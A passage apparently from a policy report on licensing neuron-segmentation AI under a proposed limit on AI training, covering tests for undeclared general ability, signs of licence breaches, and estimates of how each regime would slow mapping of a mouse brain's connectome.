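Even random parameters give a classifier useful information, since it does better with them than the 0.1 percent expected from guessing. An agency that didn't use an untrained network for comparison would therefore find "general ability" in every model it tested. The network trained without labels scores about 0.5 on the scale at the fifth layer, so a pass mark meant to catch undeclared training on photographs would have to be well below 0.5.

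The first layer is a poor place to test whether a model is narrow. Yuki Asano, Christian Rupprecht and Andrea Vedaldi reported in 2020 that a single image, altered in many ways, could train a network's first few layers as well as millions of photographs could. These layers mostly detect edges and textures, which are also abundant in brain tissue. A segmenter trained as declared would probably beat the untrained network in these layers, but in the deeper layers it should fall well short of a network trained on photographs.

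Another result shows why the agency should measure the training needed as well as the final accuracy. Kaiming He, Ross Girshick and Piotr Dollár found in 2018 that networks for locating objects in photographs did as well from a random start as after pretraining on ImageNet, if they trained for longer. Comparing only the final scores would not have revealed that the pretrained networks needed less further training.

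The comparison networks must also have the same design as the submitted one, because design can matter more than training data, as Fuster-Barceló and Uhlmann's mitochondria tests suggested.

Most published transfer results in microscopy are for models trained on photographs and then applied to microscope images, but the test needs transfer in the opposite direction. Before setting a pass mark, an agency would have to try the test on known segmenters, such as SegNeuron and the networks in Catena. Some may be too small for the test. If a network learns little even when the agency trains it on photographs, the two ends of the scale are nearly equal and N is meaningless. The agency could then pass the network, because it is too small to have much general ability.

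A low score is weaker evidence than a high one because it covers only the tasks the agency tried, and a simple classifier may miss information that further training would bring out.

The test also can't detect whether a laboratory has found a better way to train general models. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10^21 FLOP. The proposed limit for one segmenter is also 10^21 FLOP. A laboratory could stay within its licence and still have enough computation to look for such methods, and the evidence would be in its code and notes.

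For organisations that also build general AI, the agency could use software to screen the code. Scher suggests an AI reviewer that reports only possible violations and keeps the rest of the code private. Inspectors would have to ensure that the review happened every time and that nobody could mislead the reviewer. For a neuroscience laboratory that trains known designs, reading the training script should be enough.

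### Signs of a breach

Undeclared data would show up in several of these checks. The rerun would fail to reproduce a checkpoint, or the network would do better on photographs than other segmenters of the same design. The records might also show that the laboratory read far more data during training than it had listed. Each of these can have an innocent explanation, such as a different software version or a dataset that someone forgot to list, so the agency should first ask the laboratory to explain.

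Shared clusters are harder to oversee because a university's neuroscientists often use the same chips as other departments. Signs of undeclared use include a bill for many more chip-hours than the declared runs need, and jobs under the laboratory's account from people the application doesn't name. Inefficiency can explain much of the excess in chip-hours, as it did on Theta. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists a simple check, comparing the declared use of computation with the user's line of business, and rates it as relatively established and not invasive.

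A large monitored facility could also record its network traffic. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that hashes and timestamps all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The operator would have to show on request that its declared jobs account for that traffic. This could reveal undeclared jobs, but inspectors would still have to judge whether the declared ones were allowed.

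The purpose of a licence can also widen gradually, through changes that each look reasonable. For example, the parameter count may grow at every renewal, the laboratory may add outputs that have little to do with wiring, or people outside neuroscience may start using the model. The agency should therefore compare each renewal with the original application as well as the previous year's, repeat the narrowness test on each major version, and watch for a rising score. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that without clear rules, inspectors have nothing to measure against. An inspector can check a model against a purpose like "segmenting neurons in macaque cortex", but not against one as broad as "analysing biological images".

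None of this would reveal a run that the laboratory never declared. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. But training a segmenter takes one chip a few hours, so the agency would have to rely on people to report undeclared runs. Scher suggests that organisations at higher risk submit regular statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions, that no restricted research is under way. In a small laboratory, the director and the person who ran the training could sign separately. The MIRI draft would also protect whistleblowers from retaliation and cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting a violation.

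An agency that finds a sign of a breach has to investigate. The MIRI draft gives a country 36 hours to acknowledge another's concern and five days to explain itself, and five days would be reasonable for a laboratory too. The draft's strongest tool, the challenge inspection, would be excessive here. It requires the agreement of both the United States and China and is limited to 20 a year in any country. A national agency could instead visit the laboratory under its own law. If a dataset were missing from the laboratory's list, the agency could ask for a correction, and it could suspend the licence if the omissions continued. If a network showed general ability that the laboratory could not explain, the agency could order the laboratory to stop using it and hand over the training records.

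## How much each limit would slow reconstruction

A limit on segmentation models would slow brain mapping mainly by leaving more errors for people to correct. Human checking is still the most time-consuming step, according to Januszewski and Rieger, even though their team at Google developed PATHFINDER to reduce it. Nobody has measured how a halt would affect this work, so every delay below is an estimate, and most depend on projections for a whole mouse brain, which no team has yet mapped.

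### Labour on the existing maps

According to Berg and colleagues, 29 experts spent 44 person-years over three years proofreading the male fly map. They first reattached stray cell bodies to their main fibres, then split the large objects that contained merge errors.

Proofreaders corrected split errors afterwards. Huang and colleagues, who worked on the same volume, describe two methods. In focused proofreading, software proposes joining two fragments and a person accepts or rejects the proposal. In orphan linking, a person searches for the neuron that a stray fragment belongs to. This is slower, at about 200 fragments per proofreader per day, or one every 2.4 minutes.

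At 2,000 working hours a year, the male fly map took about 32 minutes per neuron. FlyWire, at 33 person-years, took about 28.

Mammalian neurons take far more work. Bae and colleagues report the work on the mouse volume in edits rather than hours. E11 Bio (2025), a non-profit developing a rival mapping method, says that tracing about 1,500 neurons took more than a million manual fixes, or roughly 700 each. That figure is too high, because software made some of the edits and proofreaders also worked on many neurons that they did not trace in full.

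Cells in the human sample needed 638 to 761 corrections each. At 200 corrections a day, that is three to four days per cell, about fifty times as long as a fly neuron took.

### From a fly brain to a mouse brain

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons and a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres. Scaling up the proofreading time for the male fly map by number of neurons gives about 18,000 person-years for a mouse brain, while scaling it by volume gives about 270,000. The first estimate is probably too low, since mouse neurons are much larger than fly neurons. The second is close to the 2023 Wellcome report's figure of 300,000 person-years, which PATHFINDER's developers used as their starting point.

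MoGen, the generator of synthetic neuron shapes, seems to offer another route to an estimate. If its 4.4 percent cut in errors would save 157 person-years, as Rieger and colleagues project, and labour falls in proportion to errors, the whole job would take

157 / 0.044 ≈ 3,570 person-years.

At the Wellcome estimate of 300,000 person-years, proofreading would take 500 people 600 years. PATHFINDER's claimed 84-fold speed-up would cut that to about 7 years. Rieger and colleagues got their lower figure by dividing the Wellcome estimate by 84, so the agreement between the two confirms neither.

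The factor of 84 may overstate how much labour PATHFINDER saves. PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors as the best earlier method, which explains a tenfold saving, and the rest presumably reflects pessimistic assumptions in the earlier estimate. A laboratory that lost PATHFINDER and went back to the best earlier software might therefore need about 36,000 person-years, not 300,000.

The other reason is that the projection leaves little time for each error. At PATHFINDER's rate of just over three million errors per cubic millimetre, a reconstruction of a mouse brain would contain about 1.6 billion. To correct them all in 3,570 person-years, each proofreader would have to find and fix one every 16 seconds. If each fixed 200 a day, the work would take about 32,000 person-years. The projection could still be right if software located the errors for proofreaders, or if proofreaders left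 the least important ones uncorrected, as both fly teams did with many thin twigs.

| Basis of the estimate | Person-years for a mouse brain | Years with 500 proofreaders |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome estimate divided by 84 | 3,570 | 7 |
| Male fly map, scaled by number of neurons | 18,000 | 37 |
| PATHFINDER's error rate, 200 corrections a day | 32,000 | 63 |
| Male fly map, scaled by volume | 270,000 | 540 |
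| Wellcome estimate, lower end | 300,000 | 600 |
| Human sample's corrections per cell, 200 a day | 900,000 | 1,800 |

Five hundred proofreaders would be about 17 times the male fly team. Finishing 300,000 person-years of work in 15 years would take 20,000 people.

### What a neuron costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading the result, cost $16,500 for the original worm map, in 2025 dollars, and about $100 for recent maps of larval zebrafish. At $100 a neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion.

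Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, gives a breakdown adapted from the Wellcome report:

- imaging: $300 million over five years
- aligning and segmenting the images: $400 million a year for two years
- proofreading: $7 billion to $21 billion over 7 to 15 years

Payne, who works at E11 Bio, puts proofreading at more than 95 percent of the total, but by these figures it is between 86 and 95 percent.

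The proofreading costs come to $100 to $300 per neuron. If $100 per neuron pays for 300,000 person-years, a proofreader earns about $23,000 a year, or $12 an hour, and spends eight and a half hours on each neuron. Correcting the human sample would cost $250 to $300 per cell at $10 an hour, which matches the upper figure. E11 Bio expects a mouse brain to cost tens of billions of dollars. That would mean something like $400 per neuron, or 40 hours at $10 an hour, for a total of $28 billion and 1.4 million person-years.

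With PATHFINDER's projected saving, proofreading would cost about $83 million, or $1.20 per neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that the latest software brings the cost of proofreading close to that of imaging, though for volumes of a cubic millimetre. But $1.20 pays for only six minutes of work per mouse neuron, a fifth of the time a much smaller fly neuron took. The seven-year estimate is therefore best read as a lower limit for today's methods.

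### What automated proofreaders can do

Software could shorten the work further by making some of the proofreaders' decisions. The available tools differ in how much training they need, so a halt would affect them differently.

*NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* (2025) describes a package that converts the three-dimensional surface of each neuron into a graph. The graph records features such as the width and branching of every section, which the software uses to find and remove merge errors. Huang and colleagues point out that NEURD relies on hand-crafted features and knowledge of neuroscience, whereas their own system learns from proofreaders' decisions. A ban on training would therefore leave most of NEURD usable.

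NEURD is already used on the mouse volume. For *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, people proofread all the neurons that sent signals, and NEURD proofread the comparison cells and the neurons that received signals. People also attached missing pieces to the neurons they proofread, which takes much of the time.

RoboEM is a neural network trained to follow a neuron through the images without crossing a membrane. *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (Collins, Huffman and Koene, 2024) cites an estimate by RoboEM's developers that it costs 400 times less than human annotation of the same accuracy. RoboEM also resolved split errors 3.5 times better than flood-filling networks.

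Autoproof, Huang and colleagues' system, is a convolutional network that makes the decision in focused proofreading, which is whether to join two fragments. It receives an image cube 130 voxels wide and two masks that mark the fragments. Huang and colleagues trained it on 40,000 decisions that people had made on the male fly and tested it on 20,000 others. About a fifth of the proposed joins in the test set were correct.

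Autoproof found 90 percent of the correct joins, and at least 90 percent of the joins it approved were right. Given 20,000 proposals, of which 4,000 were correct, it would approve about 4,000 and be right on 3,600. A proofreader who checked only the approved joins would get 90 percent of the value for 20 percent of the effort. Adding information about the fragments' shapes and synapses slightly improved the results.

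Huang and colleagues then ran the network on about a million stray fragments that nobody had examined. It attached 200,000 of them to neurons without human approval, at a threshold with an expected error rate below 3 percent. This raised the share of synapses with both sides on an identified neuron by 1.3 percentage points. A person attaching 200 fragments a day would have needed four years. But the project would otherwise have left those fragments alone, so the software made the map more complete without saving labour.

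A laboratory can't train a system like Autoproof until people have proofread part of the volume. Even at the slower pace of orphan linking, one person could make 40,000 decisions in only about ten months. Huang and colleagues have not examined whether a network trained on one reconstruction works on another. Under a ban on training, a new fly project might have to use the old network without knowing whether it worked.

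### Language models and vision transformers as proofreaders

General AI models can also inspect reconstructed neurons. ConnectomeBench tested language models, mostly from 2025, on pictures of these neurons. The models were about 75 to 85 percent accurate at correcting split errors, where guessing would score 50 percent, but they generally struggled to identify merge errors.

In ConnectomeBench2, the successor to ConnectomeBench, Brown and colleagues trained a vision transformer on both microscope images and the neurons' shapes. They report that it matched human accuracy in four species at correcting split errors and identifying merge errors. On familiar data, its confidence also closely matched how often it was right. A laboratory could therefore accept such a model's decisions at sites where its confidence was high and send the rest to people.

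*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared general models with specialised ones on ConnectomeBench2. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of a model's accuracy on "yes" cases and its accuracy on "no" cases.

| Model | Training for this task | Split errors | Merge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | None | 63–73 | 57–68 |
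| The same two models | Four examples in the prompt | 66–76 | 62–68 |
| Gemma 4 12B, a language model that accepts images | Fine-tuned on the full dataset | 95.0 | 90.9 |
| ConnectomeBench2's vision transformer, images only | Trained on the full dataset | 94.2 | 91.1 |

The first two rows come from a smaller test on mouse and fly tissue, so they are only roughly comparable with the others, but the gap is large enough to show that training matters more than general ability. Under a halt that permitted inference but not training, laboratories could still run the best commercial models, but these would get about a quarter to two-fifths of decisions wrong.

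The licence proposed in earlier sections would not let a laboratory fine-tune Gemma, a 12-billion-parameter model trained on text. Laboratories would lose almost no accuracy on species the models had seen in training, where the vision transformer did equally well. On merge errors in human tissue, which none of the models had seen in training, Gemma scored 77.3 and the best specialised network 66.9. Li and colleagues consider this advantage the main reason to use a language model. However, ConnectomeBench2's full test set contains only 60 human merge sites, so the difference may depend on a few dozen cases.

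Even an accurate proofreading model leaves work for people. At 94 percent accuracy, a model judging 1.6 billion sites would get about 96 million wrong.

### Whether imaging is the real bottleneck

If microscopes needed longer than proofreaders to do their part, limits on AI would hardly matter. Collins and colleagues calculate how long it would take to image a mouse brain with three kinds of electron microscope:

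| System | Cost per microscope | Time with one microscope | Time with $100 million of microscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated transmission microscope (2020) | $250,000 | 1,500 years | 3.75 years |
| Multi-beam microscope, as used for H01 | $4 million | 438 years | 17.5 years |
| Beam-deflection microscope (2024, projected) | $500,000 | 140 years | 0.69 years |

The last row is probably optimistic. That microscope's developers expect four of them to image a cubic millimetre in 37 days if they run 65 percent of the time. At that rate, 200 microscopes would need about a year to image a mouse brain.

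Collins and colleagues calculate that one automated machine would take 8.56 years to cut the sections, though a project could shorten this by dividing the brain among several machines or using wider blades.

Imaging could therefore take between one and 17 years, and proofreading would take about seven at PATHFINDER's projected rate. Much of this work can overlap, so the slower stage would largely determine the total time. Berg and colleagues, for example, repeated their main proofreading steps on each hemisphere and the nerve cord as the images became available. With the multi-beam microscopes, the objection is right, and a modest increase in proofreading would not delay the map.

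Imaging is the bottleneck only if proofreading stays cheap, which requires very accurate reconstruction software. A strict halt could take that software away from laboratories that already have it. Proofreading costs about as much as the microscopes at PATHFINDER's projected $83 million, but 70 times as much at $7 billion. Collins and colleagues, who wrote before PATHFINDER, call image processing an even larger bottleneck than imaging, though they assume it will improve in time.

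Many small laboratories have no suitable microscope, so imaging may limit the speed of their reconstructions whatever the rules on AI. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) reports that Davi Bock, whose laboratory took the images for FlyWire, plans to image smaller samples for researchers who lack access.

Computing could also become the bottleneck, because PATHFINDER starts from a flood-filled segmentation. That step alone would take about 78 years for a mouse brain on the 16 H100 chips that the MIRI draft agreement leaves unmonitored.

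### Five regimes compared

The estimates below are for a mouse brain with 500 proofreaders, starting from 3,570 person-years. They also need an assumption about progress. Suppose that software would continue to cut the labour tenfold every seven years, roughly the improvement between Google's flood-filling paper of 2018 and PATHFINDER in 2025. The time T then follows from

3,570 = 500 × (7 / ln 10) × (10^(T/7) − 1),

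which gives about 3.7 years instead of 7. At half that rate of progress, the work would take 4.7 years.

| Regime | Estimated proofreading time | Stage that sets the pace |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 4 to 7 years | Imaging or proofreading, depending on the microscopes |
| Electron-microscope data only | 4 to 8 years | Imaging or proofreading |
| Training with frozen methods | 5 to 7 years, or about 70 if the approved list omits joining by shape | Imaging or proofreading, but proofreading in the worse case |
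| No automated proofreaders | 5 to 7 years, or about 70 if the ban covers joining by shape | Imaging or proofreading, but proofreading in the worse case |
| No new training | 7 to 12 years if old models suit the tissue, about 70 if they don't | Proofreading |

**No limits.** The upper figure assumes that methods stop improving anyway, which is possible, since nobody knows whether the past rate will last.

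**Electron-microscope data only.** Earlier tests suggest that pretraining on photographs reduces errors in mouse cortex by about 10 percent at best, and that MoGen's synthetic shapes reduce them by 4.4 percent. Losing both would add about a year to a seven-year job. The rule would do more harm by excluding light microscopy. E11 Bio's method, PRISM, gives each neuron a combination of proteins that appears as a colour code, so software can match fragments of the same cell across a gap. Payne predicts that PRISM will cut the cost of a mouse map a hundredfold within five years. E11 Bio has an interest in that prediction, and had demonstrated the method only on part of a mouse hippocampus when Payne made it. If the prediction is even partly right, this rule would slow reconstruction more than the table shows.

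**Training with frozen methods.** Laboratories could still retrain approved designs on new examples from proofreaders, and accuracy would improve somewhat, as it did when Brown and colleagues gave their model more data. The 5-year figure assumes that half of past progress came from data. Which designs are on the approved list matters more than the freeze itself, because a list compiled from Catena would leave out PATHFINDER's shape classifier and increase errors about tenfold.

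How much a ban on automated proofreaders would slow reconstruction depends on where the authority draws the line between segmenting and proofreading. PATHFINDER's classifier and Autoproof both decide whether two fragments belong together. If the ban covered only tools that correct a finished segmentation, laboratories would lose some future improvement. If it covered every model that decides on joins, they would go back to an error rate ten times as high. An authority worried about software acting by itself could instead require people to approve the joins, which on Autoproof's figures would still save 80 percent of the effort in focused proofreading.

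If new training were banned, the delay would depend on how well old models handle new tissue. In Li and colleagues' tests, the best specialised network made about 70 percent more mistakes on human and zebrafish tissue than on the mouse and fly tissue it was trained on. Applying that increase to the whole pipeline would turn 7 years into 12. This estimate is crude, because the test measured decisions about proposed corrections, not errors in segmentation. The delay might be shorter for a mouse brain, since PATHFINDER was trained on mouse cortex, or longer in regions whose neurons look different. It would probably be much longer for a macaque brain. The laboratory also couldn't train models on its own corrections, so the last neuron would take as long to proofread as the first.

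A freeze adds little time to a short project, but the delay grows with the amount of work, so all these gaps widen if the starting estimate is too low. With 32,000 person-years of proofreading, the same calculation gives 9 years without limits and 63 with methods that never improve.

### Smaller volumes and temporary halts

Most laboratories will apply for far less than a mouse brain. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex is a five-hundredth of that volume, so by the same arithmetic it would need 7 person-years of proofreading with PATHFINDER and about 70 with the best earlier software. Ten proofreaders would finish in nine months with PATHFINDER or seven years with the earlier software. The proposed licence would add ten working days for review before training started. Imaging the mouse volume took about six months, so a laboratory could apply during imaging and lose no time.

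A halt might also end before the images were ready. Imaging could continue during a ban on training, so a team that needed four or five years to image a mouse brain could segment it afterwards with newer models. It would have to keep the raw images until then. At the 2023 price of about $11 per terabyte that Collins and colleagues use, disks for an exabyte would cost around $11 million, not counting backups or the machines to run the disks. Payne estimates that cloud storage would cost more than $1 billion and expects large projects to compress their images as they arrive. Trained networks achieve the highest compression ratios, so a team that planned to wait would need to train its compression model before the halt began.
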